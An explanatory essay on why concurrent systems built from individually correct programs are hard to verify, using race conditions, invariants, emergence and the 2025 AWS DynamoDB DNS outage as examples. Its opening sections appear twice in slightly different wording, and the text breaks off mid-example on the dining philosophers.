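# Why systems of interacting, individually understandable algorithms are hard to verify

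## What does it mean to understand every part but not the whole?

A concurrent system is a set of programs that run at the same time and affect one another. Engineers call the system distributed if the programs run on separate computers and cooperate by sending messages. Airline booking, card payments, mobile telephony and power grid control all depend on such systems. Many of the programs in them are short enough for one engineer to read and follow, but it is much harder to predict what thousands of them will do together. Programs that each work on their own can block or overload one another, and there may be no line of code that anybody would call a mistake.

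Verifying a system means trying to determine by mathematical proof, rather than by testing, whether it meets its requirements. For interacting programs, the central question is whether, and under what conditions, designing each one correctly guarantees that they behave safely together.

A component is one program, controller or device that runs its own algorithm and exchanges messages or shares data with others. For example, a thermostat is a component, and the reading it sends to a boiler is a message. A component's state is everything it holds at one moment, which for the thermostat is the last temperature it read and whether it is calling for heat. The system's state consists of the states of all its components plus any messages still in transit. Composition means connecting components so that they run together and affect one another. Their joint behaviour is the set of all sequences of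 states the system can then go through, and a single run is only one of those sequences.

### The shared counter

Suppose a museum has two doors, and a program at each, A and B, counts visitors by adding one to a shared counter in a computer's memory. The processor typically carries out each addition in three steps: it copies the counter into a private scratch location, adds one to the copy, and writes the copy back. *Concurrency*, a chapter of an operating systems textbook (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2021), traces what can happen when the counter stands at 50 and the computer switches from one program to the other partway through these steps.

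| Step | A's private copy | B's private copy | Counter in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads | 50 | – | 50 |
| A adds one | 51 | – | 50 |
| B reads | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| B adds one | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| B writes | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| A writes | 51 | 51 | 51 |

Two people came in, but the counter went up by only one. Each program followed its code correctly, and either one running alone would always have counted correctly.

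An interleaving is one possible order for the steps of several running components. Each program here has three steps, which stay in their own order, so choosing which three of the six places go to A determines the interleaving. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose. The total is correct only if one program reads after the other has written. Since each program reads first and writes last, all three steps of one must come before all three steps of the other, which happens in only 2 of the 20 interleavings. In the other 18, both programs read 50 before either has written, and both write 51. Engineers call this kind of fault, where the result depends on the relative timing of components, a race condition.

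The 20 orders are not equally likely, because a computer usually lets a program run for a long stretch before switching, so we can't conclude that the museum loses a visitor nine times in ten. When Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau had two threads (strands of one program that share its memory) each add one to a counter ten million times, one run gave the correct 20,000,000. Two others gave 19,345,221 and 19,221,041, a loss of between 3 and 4 percent. In Brown University's *Lecture 20*, four threads should have reached 40,000,000, but one run printed 15,285,711. The lecture also describes how a compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, can replace the loop of repeated additions with a single addition of ten million. This makes lost updates rarer, but each one loses ten million instead of one, so the program appears to work until a run eventually prints 30,000,000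 or even 20,000,000.

If two loops, A and B, each add 1 to a shared total ten million times, the total can end as low as 2, though most people guess ten million. This happens if A reads 0 and pauses while B completes all but one of its rounds. A then writes 1, overwriting B's total. B reads that 1 to start its last round, then pauses while A finishes its remaining rounds. Finally, B writes 2. A scheduler is unlikely to produce this order, but nothing in either program prevents it.

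The usual fix is to make the three steps indivisible, using either a special processor instruction or a lock, a marker that only one program can hold at a time while the others wait for it. Locks fix the counter but introduce a different fault, discussed below.

### What counts as correct

We can call a counter value of 51 wrong only after someone has stated what the value should be. A specification states exactly what a component or system must do, and people judge its correctness against that statement. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025), Leslie Lamport, who won the Turing Award for his work on concurrent systems, treats an execution as a sequence of states and a property as something true or false of a single execution. He defines a program as correct if every possible execution has the properties its designers want, so one bad interleaving out of 20 makes it incorrect.

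A safety property requires that something bad never happens. In the museum example, the counter must never read anything other than 52 once both programs have finished. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as each program finishing. The racing counter has this liveness property but lacks the safety property. Safety properties alone are not enough, because a system that does nothing satisfies all of them, as noted in the newsletter Computer Things. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed in the 1980s that every correctness property is a safety property combined with a liveness property, a result that Lamport (2024) recounts in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. "Safety" is a technical term here. A violation need not hurt anyone, and a system that has all its stated safety properties can still be dangerous if those properties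 leave out a hazard.

If a run violates a safety property, the violation has occurred by some definite moment, so a recording up to that moment is enough to show it. No finite recording can show that a run violates a liveness property, because the required event might still happen later.

Proving a safety property usually requires finding an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. Lamport introduces the idea with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. Starting from 12 and 16, the states are (12, 16), (12, 4), (8, 4), (4, 4), and the answer is 4. The invariant is that the current pair has the same greatest common divisor as the original pair, so when the two numbers become equal, that number is the answer.

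The faulty counter also has invariants. Suppose any number of programs each add one to a counter that starts at 0, using the same three steps. The counter never exceeds the number of programs that have finished. The proof uses a second condition, that no program waiting to write has read a value larger than the number finished. A program therefore writes at most one more than that number, and its write raises the number finished by one, so both conditions still hold. This argument covers every interleaving without listing any. It also depends on a quantity, the number of programs finished, that appears nowhere in any component's code.

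In a proof about a single program, each step has to preserve only what the proof asserts about that program. When several programs interact, Lamport explains, each step must also preserve what the proof asserts about all the others, a condition called interference freedom. Even when two programs each add one to a shared total in a single indivisible step, his method can prove that the total rises by two only if the conditions on one program mention how far the other has got.

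Testing means running the system and observing what it does. Lamport would be content with a program that did the right thing 99.99 percent of the time, and he grants that thorough testing can achieve this for many ordinary programs. He thinks it can't for most concurrent ones, because tests reach only a tiny fraction of the possible executions, and which fraction depends on circumstances. A program that has run properly for years can start failing often after a small change to the hardware, the operating system or the other programs on the machine. The compiler's change to the Brown counter is a small example of the same effect, except that it made failures rarer. Verification aims to cover every execution, either through a proof or through model checking, which automatically explores every reachable state of a model. In practice the models are small instances with few components, and an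 engineer still has to judge whether success there justifies confidence in the real system.

People who say they "understand" a system may mean that they can follow each component's code, predict what the system will do, or prove that it meets a specification. Someone can do one of these without being able to do the others. Anyone can follow the counter programs, but nobody can predict the total of a particular run without knowing the timing. Even so, the proof that two such programs never push the total above 2 is only a few lines long. By contrast, a schoolchild can predict any run of Euclid's method by carrying it out, but Lamport believes that most engineers and many scientists could not explain why it works. So a network may be verifiable even if engineers cannot predict its behaviour, and having read all its code gives them little reason to trust it.

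### Where the fault lies

After a failure, the claim that "the component was correct" can mean that the component met its written specification, that the specification described the right behavior, or that the component works properly with the others actually connected to it.

If the museum's sensor counts a pushchair as a second visitor, it has broken its specification, and ordinary testing of the sensor has a good chance of catching the error. But if both doors count arrivals perfectly and fire regulations limit how many people may be inside at once, the building can still overfill even though every component meets its specification, because nobody required the doors to count departures. John Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, calls such cases unanticipated requirements. He suspects they are common in large systems because the missing requirement may involve a concept that applies only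 to the whole system. One of his examples is "collision", which has no meaning for a car's brakes or steering considered separately.

The remaining faults exist only in the combination. *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, a chapter by Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues on networks of computers that control physical equipment, gives a seat-reservation system as an example. One type of process locks the payment record and then the seat record. Another type locks them in the opposite order. Any number of processes of the same type can run together indefinitely. If the two types run together, sooner or later one process holds the payment record and waits for the seat record while another holds the seat record and waits for the payment record, so neither can ever continue. Engineers call this a deadlock, and it is caused by the same locks that protect each record from the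 museum's problem.

Rushby describes the general pattern using three components, A, B and C. Engineers verify that A and B together deliver one property, and that A and C together deliver another. When all three run together, some behaviour of C that nobody considered disrupts the interaction between A and B, even though each component still meets its written requirements. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

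The boundary between these cases depends on how the specification is worded. If each door program must "raise the counter by one, provided nothing else changes it meanwhile", both programs are correct and the lost visitor is a fault of the combination. If each must "raise the counter by one whatever else is running", both programs are broken, though the code and the failure are the same. For this reason, Lamport insists that designers state what a program assumes about its environment, and he counts unanticipated behaviour of the environment as a serious source of errors in concurrent programs. We learn little from an investigator's report that every component was correct until we know what assumptions the specifications contain.

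### Emergence without surprise

Behaviour that belongs to the whole but to none of its parts is often called emergent. The word has a bad reputation among engineers, partly because many people use it to mean "we didn't see that coming". Some researchers even define emergent behaviour as behaviour that surprises an observer because its causes are not obvious to them. Stepney, Polack and Turner, in *Engineering Emergence*, object that a scientific property cannot depend on somebody's ignorance. Their example comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each tick according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. A pattern of five cells, called the glider, travels diagonally across the grid. If emergence required surprise, the glider would be emergent only to someone who had never seen or heard of it before. Kopetz and colleagues add that two observers with different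 knowledge would classify the same event differently.

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau defines emergence without reference to an observer. A feature of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's parts, the rule by which they change, its starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulating the system step by step. The R pentomino, another five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, throws out debris and gliders in all directions. The rule fits in one sentence, but nobody knows how to tell from the rule alone whether the pattern will grow forever. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Being a circle is also a feature of the whole, since no single point has a shape, but anyone who knows that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre can infer it at once. Bedau's later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy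 of Weak Emergence*, treats this difference as one of degree, with some features easier to derive by a short cut than others.

Rushby argues that behaviour looks emergent until somebody explains it, so weak emergence only reflects the weakness of current theories. Bedau answers that weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them, and that even an unimaginably fast calculator would have to go through the steps. I think the two positions are less opposed than they sound.

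## What does it mean to understand every part but not the whole?

A concurrent system is a set of programs that run at the same time and affect one another. Engineers call the system distributed if the programs run on separate computers and cooperate by sending messages. Airline booking, card payments, mobile telephony and the control of power grids all depend on such systems, and many of the programs in them are short enough for one engineer to read and understand. It is much harder to predict what thousands of them will do together. Programs that work individually can block or overload one another, and there may be no line of code that anybody would call a mistake.

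Verification means trying to determine by mathematical proof, rather than by testing, whether a system meets its requirements. For interacting programs, the central question is whether, and under what conditions, designing each program correctly guarantees that they behave safely together.

A component is a program, controller or device that runs its own algorithm and exchanges messages or shares data with other components. For example, a thermostat is a component, and the reading it sends to a boiler is a message. A component's state is everything it holds at one moment. For the thermostat, that is the last temperature it read and whether it is calling for heat. The state of the system consists of the states of all its components plus any messages still in transit. Composition means connecting components so that they run together and affect one another. A run is one sequence of states the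 connected system can go through, and the components' joint behaviour is the set of all possible runs.

### The shared counter

Suppose a museum has two doors, with a program at each, A and B, to count visitors. Both programs add to the same counter in a computer's memory. The processor typically carries out "add one to the counter" in three steps: it copies the counter into a private scratch location, adds one to the copy, and writes the copy back. *Concurrency* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2021), a chapter of an operating systems textbook, traces what can happen when the counter stands at 50 and the computer switches from one program to the other partway through these steps.

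| Step | A's private copy | B's private copy | Counter in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads | 50 | – | 50 |
| A adds one | 51 | – | 50 |
| B reads | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| B adds one | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| B writes | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| A writes | 51 | 51 | 51 |

Two people came in, but the counter went up by only one. Each program followed its code exactly, and either would always have counted correctly if it had run alone.

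An interleaving is one possible order for the steps of several running components. Each program here has three steps that stay in order, so an interleaving is determined by which three of the six positions A's steps take. That gives 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 interleavings. The total is correct only if one program reads after the other has written. Reading is each program's first step and writing is its last, so one program must finish before the other starts, which happens in only 2 of the 20 interleavings. In the other 18, both programs read 50 before either has written, and both write 51. Engineers call this kind of fault, where the result depends on the relative timing of components, a race condition.

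The 20 orders are not equally likely, because a computer usually lets a program run for a long stretch before switching, so the museum won't necessarily lose a visitor nine times in ten. When Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau had two threads (strands of one program that share its memory) each add one to a counter ten million times, one run gave the correct 20,000,000. Two others gave 19,345,221 and 19,221,041, a loss of between 3 and 4 percent. In an example from Brown University's *Lecture 20*, four threads should have reached 40,000,000, but one run printed 15,285,711. The lecture also shows that a compiler, the tool that translates source code into machine instructions, can detect that the loop only adds one repeatedly and replace it with a single addition of ten million. This makes the fault rarer but each lost addition ten million times larger, so the program appears to work until, after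 enough runs, it prints 30,000,000 or even 20,000,000.

If two loops, A and B, each add 1 to a shared total ten million times, the final total can be as low as 2. Suppose A reads 0 and pauses. B completes all but its last round, and then A writes 1, erasing B's additions. B starts its last round by reading that 1, then pauses while A completes its remaining rounds. Finally, B writes 2. A computer is unlikely to produce this order, but nothing in either program rules it out.

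The usual fix is to make the three steps indivisible, using either a special processor instruction or a lock, a marker that only one program can hold at a time while the others wait for it. Locks solve the counter problem but introduce a fault of their own, described below.

### What counts as correct

We can call a counter value of 51 wrong only if someone has stated what the value should be. A specification is an exact statement of what a component or system must do, and people judge correctness against it. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Leslie Lamport (2025) treats an execution as a sequence of states and a property as something true or false of a single execution. He defines a program as correct if every possible execution has the properties its designers want, so one bad interleaving out of 20 makes the program incorrect.

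A safety property requires that something bad never happens. In the museum example, the counter must never hold a value other than 52 once both programs have finished. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as each program finishing. The racing counter satisfies only the liveness property, while a program that never starts satisfies only the safety property. The newsletter Computer Things makes the general point that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recounts how Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider showed that every correctness property is a safety property combined with a liveness property. "Safety" is a technical term here. Violating a safety property need not hurt anyone, and a system that satisfies all its stated safety properties can still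 be dangerous if those properties leave something out.

If a run breaks a safety property, the violation has happened by some point in the run, and a recording up to that point is evidence of it. But no finite recording shows that a liveness property has failed, because the required event might still happen.

To prove a safety property, we usually look for an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. Lamport introduces the idea with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. Starting from 12 and 16, the states are (12, 16), (12, 4), (8, 4) and (4, 4), so the answer is 4. The invariant is that the current pair has the same greatest common divisor as the original pair. Once the two numbers are equal, their greatest common divisor is the number itself, so that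 number is the answer.

The faulty counter also has invariants. Suppose any number of programs each add one to a counter that starts at 0, using the same three steps. The counter never exceeds the number of programs that have finished. Proving this requires a second condition, that no program waiting to write has read a value larger than the number finished. When a program writes, it writes at most one more than the number finished, and the write itself raises that number by one, so both conditions still hold. The argument covers every interleaving without listing any. It also depends on the number of programs finished, which appears nowhere in any component's code.

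In a proof about a single program, each step has to preserve only what the proof asserts about that program. When several programs interact, Lamport explains, each step must also preserve what the proof asserts about all the others, a condition called interference freedom. Even when two programs each add one to a shared total in a single indivisible step, proving that the total rises by two requires conditions on one program that mention how far the other has got.

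Testing means running the system and observing what happens. Lamport would be content with a program that worked correctly 99.99 percent of the time, and he grants that thorough testing can achieve this for many programs. He thinks it can't for most concurrent programs, because tests reach only a tiny fraction of the possible executions, and which fraction depends on circumstances. A program that has run properly for years can start failing often after a small change to the hardware, the operating system or the other programs on the machine. Verification aims to cover every execution, either through a proof or through model checking, which automatically explores every reachable state of a model. In practice the models are small instances with few components, and an engineer still has to judge whether success there justifies confidence in the real system.

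People who say they "understand" a system may mean that they can follow each component's code, predict what the system will do, or prove that it meets a specification. Someone can be able to do one of these without being able to do the others. Anyone can follow the code of the counter programs, and a few lines are enough to prove that two such programs never push the counter from 0 to above 2, but nobody can predict the total of a particular run without knowing the timing. A schoolchild can predict any run of Euclid's method by carrying it out, but Lamport believes that most engineers and many scientists could not explain why it works. So a network may still be verifiable even if engineers cannot predict its behaviour, and having read all the code is not much of a reason to trust the network.

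### Where the fault lies

After a failure, the claim that "the component was correct" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that the component met its written specification, that the specification described the right behavior, or that the component works properly with the others actually connected to it.

If the program at one door counts a pushchair as a second visitor, that component has broken its specification, and ordinary testing of it has a good chance of finding the error. Now suppose both doors count arrivals perfectly, but fire regulations limit how many people may be inside at once. Every component meets its specification and the building still overfills, because nobody specified that departures should be counted too. John Rushby, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, calls such cases unanticipated requirements. He suggests that the missing requirement can be hard to think of because it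 may involve a concept that applies only to the whole system. In an example he cites, the concept of "collision" doesn't apply to a car's brakes or steering considered separately.

Other faults exist only in the combination. *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, a chapter by Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues on networks of computers that control physical equipment, describes a seat-reservation system with two types of process. One type locks the payment record and then the seat record. The other locks the seat record first. Processes of one type alone can run together indefinitely. When both types run, one process may eventually hold the payment record and wait for the seat record while another holds the seat record and waits for the payment record, so both wait forever. Engineers call this a deadlock, and it is caused by the same locks that protect each record against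 the museum's problem.

Rushby describes the general pattern using three components. Engineers verify that A and B together deliver one property, and that A and C together deliver another. When they run all three, some behaviour of C that nobody considered disrupts the interaction between A and B, even though A and B are behaving correctly and C meets every requirement set for it. He notes that this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

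Whether a fault lies in the components or in their combination depends on how the specification is worded. If each door program must "raise the counter by one, provided nothing else changes it meanwhile", both programs are correct and the lost visitor is a fault of the combination. The same code, with the same failure, is incorrect if each program must "raise the counter by one whatever else is running". For this reason, Lamport insists that designers state what a program assumes about its environment, and he counts unanticipated behaviour of the environment as a serious source of errors in concurrent programs. Readers learn little from a report that every component was correct unless it also gives the specifications, including their assumptions.

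### Emergence without surprise

Behaviour that belongs to the whole system but to none of its parts is often called emergent. In this broad sense, emergence includes most of what people build systems to do. *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence* (Axelsson, 2022) describes engineering as pursuing some emergent behaviour and avoiding the rest. But many people use the word for behaviour they didn't expect, and some researchers formally define emergent behaviour as behaviour that surprises an observer because its causes are not obvious to them.

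Stepney, Polack and Turner argue in *Engineering Emergence* that surprise cannot define emergence, because a scientific property cannot depend on somebody's ignorance. Their example is from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each tick according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. A five-cell pattern called the glider travels diagonally across the grid. If surprise were the test, the glider would be emergent only the first time someone saw it, and only if they hadn't been told to expect it. Kopetz and colleagues add that two observers with different knowledge would classify the same event differently. They ask instead whether explaining the behaviour requires concepts that have no place in a description of the isolated parts. Deadlock meets this test because a process running alone cannot wait forever for another. It still does, even though computer scientists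 have been able to explain deadlock fully since about 1970.

In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau gives a stricter definition that also leaves out the observer. A feature of a whole system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's parts, the rule by which they change, and the external conditions (the starting state and whatever reaches the system from outside), but only by simulating the changes step by step. For example, the R pentomino, another five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, throws out debris and gliders as it spreads. The game's rule fits in one sentence, but nobody knows how to tell from the rule whether the pattern will grow forever without running it. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Being a circle is also a feature of the whole, since no single point has a shape, but it is not weakly emergent, because anyone who knows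 that all the points lie at the same distance from a centre can infer it at once. Bedau's later paper, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, treats this difference as one of degree.

Rushby argues that behaviour looks emergent only until somebody explains it, so weak emergence just reflects the weakness of current theories. Bedau replies that weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, not on which ones people have found, and that even an unimaginably fast calculator would have to go through the steps. This answers the objection to the definition, but the definition is still hard to apply. Showing that a feature is weakly emergent means showing that no short cut exists, and an engineer facing a real network can usually say only that nobody has found one.

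By Bedau's standard, the lost visitor and the deadlock hardly count as emergent, because we can derive each of them in a few sentences without simulation. A fault can therefore exist only in the combination and still be easy to explain, once somebody thinks to look at the right two components together. Even where simulation is the only way to derive a behavior, it gives less than a verifier needs. Bedau counts accidents along the way among the external conditions that a simulation takes as given, and for interacting programs those accidents include the timing. Each simulation then follows a single interleaving, while a specification covers all of them, and their number grows steeply with each added component.

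## How can the order of events defeat correct programs?

The museum loses a visitor because one program acts on a number that another has since changed. The same kind of fault started the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS rents out computing over the internet, and its customers and many of its own services depend on its database service, DynamoDB. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, computers that looked up DynamoDB's address in the Northern Virginia region started getting an empty answer. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)*, engineers had restored the address by 2:25 am, but other services kept failing until the afternoon, partly because one of them was overwhelmed by its backlog during the recovery. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, later gave a more detailed account in a talk at AWS's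 re:Invent conference, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

### The Planner and the Enactors

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into the numerical addresses that computers connect to. DynamoDB's endpoints, the names that customers connect to, lead to hundreds of load balancers in each region, which distribute incoming requests among servers. The DNS records must change whenever AWS adds capacity or something breaks, so two kinds of program keep them up to date. The Planner monitors the load balancers and periodically writes a plan, a file that lists which of them should receive traffic and in what proportions. An Enactor picks up the latest plan and applies it through Route 53, Amazon's DNS service, one endpoint at a time.

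Three Enactors do the same work independently, each in a different availability zone (a separate group of data centres), so updates continue even if one zone fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. To update an endpoint, it must hold that endpoint's lock. If another Enactor has the lock, it waits and tries again.

Each plan has its own set of DNS records, and the public name points to the set in use. Switching plans means changing one pointer, and an operator can undo a bad change by pointing back to an earlier set. Old sets accumulate, so after an Enactor finishes applying a plan, it cleans up by deleting plans much older than the one it applied.

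### How the address disappeared

Enactors normally get the locks about equally often. That night one of them failed to get a lock several times in a row, which Howard called very unusual, and it fell further behind with each wait. The table shows what happened next, according to AWS, with plan numbers that Howard made up for illustration.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force |
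|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than the one in force | – | An earlier plan |
| 2 | Waits for locks | Applies plan 145 | 145 |
| 3 | – | Starts to clean up plans much older than 145 | 145 |
| 4 | Applies plan 110 | – | 110 |
| 5 | – | Deletes plan 110 | None |

The check in step 1 was correct when it ran, but its result was out of date by step 4. The clean-up relied on the assumption that a plan so far behind could not be in use, which step 4 made false. Howard's team had foreseen that an old plan might briefly replace a newer one, and accepted this because some Enactor would soon install a newer plan again. They had not foreseen that the old plan might be old enough for the clean-up to delete.

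The design assumed that a delayed Enactor would not fall too many plans behind. Suppose the Planner writes *r* plans an hour and the clean-up deletes plans more than *k* generations behind. An Enactor stuck for *d* hours is about *r* × *d* generations behind, so the fault can occur only if *r* × *d* is greater than *k*. The Planner sets *r*, but nothing in the Enactor's code limits *d*, which depends on how often the other Enactors take the locks. Howard said that most new plans came from routine changes that could have waited, and that the race would never have surfaced if the Planner had produced fewer plans.

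After the address was gone, the Enactors were still running and had newer plans that could have ended the outage quickly, but every update failed until engineers stepped in. Each update also writes a rollback record pointing to the plan most recently in force, and Route 53 makes both changes or neither. That plan was missing, and the Enactors' code could not handle a rollback record that pointed to a missing plan.

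Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that this second fault was the real bug and that the race merely exposed it. On the published explanation, an operator who deleted the same record by hand would have caused the same outage without any race. This seems right about the length of the outage, since Howard himself said that AWS would have recovered from the race very quickly if the Enactors had kept going. A fairly ordinary test, running a single Enactor with the current plan missing, might therefore have caught the fault that caused most of the damage. The race is still needed to explain why the address vanished, because nobody had deleted anything by hand that night.

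All of the mechanisms involved were meant to make the system more reliable. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five: the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. Waiting for the locks delayed the slow Enactor. Howard said the protocol was safe without them, and that his team had added them to make the system's behaviour easier to reason about.

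### Reproducing the race with a model checker

Ten days after the outage, Younas rebuilt a simplified version of the system from AWS's summary in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker* (2025). His model has one Planner and two Enactors, and it tracks which plan is in force, which plans the clean-up has deleted, and whether the address works. The model checker, Spin, reported a violation after storing 23,201 distinct states and following 34,440 transitions, and it produced the sequence of steps that led to the violation.

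In that sequence, the fast Enactor applies plan 4 and begins cleaning up. It deletes plans 1 and 2 but keeps plan 3, which is too recent to delete. The slow Enactor then applies plan 3. When the fast Enactor resumes its clean-up, it deletes plan 3, and the address stops working.

Younas first asked Spin to check that the address keeps working even after an older plan has replaced a newer one. He then reread AWS's summary and found a simpler invariant in it: the plan in force must never be a deleted plan. Let *c* be the number of the plan in force, with 0 meaning that no Enactor has applied one yet. The invariant is then

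□ (*c* > 0 → ¬deleted(*c*))

The box means "in every state of every run", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". Spin found essentially the same violation of this version.

In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Murat Demirbas built on Younas's work using TLA+, Lamport's language for describing systems mathematically. Demirbas had ChatGPT translate the Spin model into TLA+, and the translation treated everything an Enactor does with a plan as one atomic (indivisible) action. That version had no race. He then split the action into three (receive a plan, apply it, clean up), and the model checker found a run that broke the invariant. In that run, one Enactor receives a plan and stalls while the other applies two later plans in turn. Just before the second clean-up, the stalled Enactor applies its old plan, which the clean-up then deletes.

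The two versions differ only in where one component can interrupt another. Someone who reads the Enactor's code from top to bottom is in effect reading the atomic version, in which the invariant holds.

### What the models leave open

Younas admits that he already knew what had gone wrong when he wrote his model, and anyone can find a bug after reading a description of it. Still, the designer of any clean-up program could have written the invariant beforehand, because it only forbids deleting something still in use. It is harder to know in advance where to divide the steps. An engineer who had started from ChatGPT's atomic version would have concluded that the system was safe, even with the right invariant.

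Engineers do find such faults in advance. *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023) describes a 2017 project on the DNS system of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An engineer used TLA+ while designing a way to coordinate snapshots and found a bug in an "optimization" he wanted to add. Triggering the bug took 12 steps in sequence, and he thought ordinary testing would have missed it. Howard similarly said of DynamoDB's race that a test might run a million times without producing the right timing.

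DynamoDB's engineers had already used TLA+ to specify the database's core replication protocol and had caught subtle bugs before release, according to a statement of theirs that Markus quoted on a TLA+ mailing list. They had no such model of the DNS system until after the outage, when they built one and found that the original design was correct. The code had diverged from that design over the years, in what Howard called little details, and those changes introduced the race. He concluded that a model made at the beginning would not necessarily have helped.

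This is a stronger objection to modelling than hindsight, and it also changes what we can learn from the outsiders' models. They show that the behaviour in AWS's summary is enough to produce the failure, even with two Enactors and a handful of plans. But the summary describes the system as it was running in October 2025, so a race in a model built from it doesn't show that the original designers made a mistake. The models also leave out much of the real system. Younas had no access to AWS's internal design, and his Enactors update a single address instead of many endpoints. Neither model represents the rollback record, so neither can explain why the Enactors failed to recover. The models also don't show how often the bad ordering would occur in practice.

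Amazon's engineers used the company's AI assistant, Amazon Q, to look for differences between the production code and their model. Some were only simplifications in the model, such as a fixed list of plans where the real Planner keeps producing new ones. Others had led to the race. The engineers corrected the code, repeated the comparison, and had the automation running again in every region by 28 October. Such a comparison can miss differences and does not prove that the code follows the model, but it can reveal drift between them, which a model alone cannot do.

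### Checks that go out of date

Demirbas identifies the race as a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines this as checking the state of a resource before using it when the state can change in between. In one of its examples, a program with full privileges checks whether a user may write to a file and then opens the file by name. If an attacker replaces the file between those two steps with a link to a file the user may not write to, the program writes there instead. In DynamoDB, an unlucky delay triggered the flaw without an attacker.

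Shortening the gap between check and use makes the fault rarer without removing it. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) gives the example of a program that takes a lock on a file, reads the file, changes it and writes it back. The lock expires after a set time, because otherwise a program that crashed while holding it would block other programs forever. Suppose the program pauses for longer than that, perhaps while its computer reclaims unused memory. A second program takes the lock and writes to the file. The first program then resumes without detecting that its lock has expired, and overwrites the second program's work. Checking the lock again just before writing does not prevent this, since the pause can fall between that check and the write. Even without a pause, the network can delay the write, and Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages arrived about 90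 seconds late.

His remedy is to have the storage check each write. Each time a program takes the lock, it gets a number higher than any given out before, and it sends this number with every write. If the storage has already accepted a write numbered 34, it rejects a late one numbered 33.

Howard describes something very similar in the DynamoDB locks. The lock is a DNS record that names its holder. Every update first deletes that record, in exactly the form the Enactor expects, and then recreates it. If another Enactor has taken the lock in the meantime, the deletion fails and Route 53 rejects the entire update. The update therefore checked who held the lock in the same atomic step as the write, but did not check the plan's age in that step.

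The failure in the table could not have happened if the age check had also been part of that step. Suppose Route 53 accepts a plan only if its number is higher than that of the plan in force, and compares and writes in one atomic step. The number in force can then only go up. An Enactor deletes only plans older than one it has already applied, and the plan in force is at least as new as that one, so no clean-up can delete it. An Enactor also cannot install a deleted plan, because every deleted plan is older than the one in force. This holds for any number of Enactors and any delay. However, operators could no longer return to an old plan without giving it a new number.

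### What atomic steps cost

Younas fixed his model more bluntly, by making the whole group of troublesome statements atomic. Large atomic steps also make proofs easier. Edsger Dijkstra, a founder of the theory of concurrent programs, pointed out in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* that if only one process at a time can be in a critical stretch of code, a proof needs to cover only the effect of each stretch separately. If the stretches can overlap, the proof must cover every combination of them, and the number of combinations grows like 2ᴺ for *N* processes.

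While one component carries out an atomic step, others have to wait. *Keeping CALM* (Alvaro, 2019) cites work in which some of the best multiprocessor key-value stores, a simple kind of database, could spend 90 percent of their time waiting for coordination. A store designed to avoid coordination ran more than a hundred times faster. The waits grow longer when the machines are farther apart. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014) describes a system that handled over 12 million transactions a second when each touched a single item and needed no coordination. The paper also uses published network delays to estimate the maximum rate for transactions that block one another while several machines agree to commit. With one common protocol, the limit was 173 a second with eight servers and slightly over 2 a second across availability zones.

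Those are close to worst cases. *Blazes* (2013) tested a program that counts words in a stream of text. The version without global coordination was 1.8 times as fast as the version with it on 5 machines, and 3 times as fast on 20.

Howard's account suggests that speed was not the reason Amazon split the Enactor's work into separate steps, although Demirbas supposes it was. Howard said that his team didn't really care about the DNS system's throughput, since any one Enactor making progress was enough. They could have used one lock for all the endpoints, but chose not to because it would have added complexity to a system that has to work during the worst outages. Even a couple of updates a second might have been plenty for much of this work, since Howard was content for routine changes to take hours. The speed figures explain why engineers in general avoid large atomic steps, but they probably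 don't explain this case.

### Deadlock

Locks also make deadlock possible. The seat-reservation system needed two types of process to deadlock, but processes can deadlock even when they all run the same program. In Dijkstra's example, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs two forks to eat. Each one thinks for a while, picks up the fork on the left, picks up the fork on the right, eats, and puts both down.

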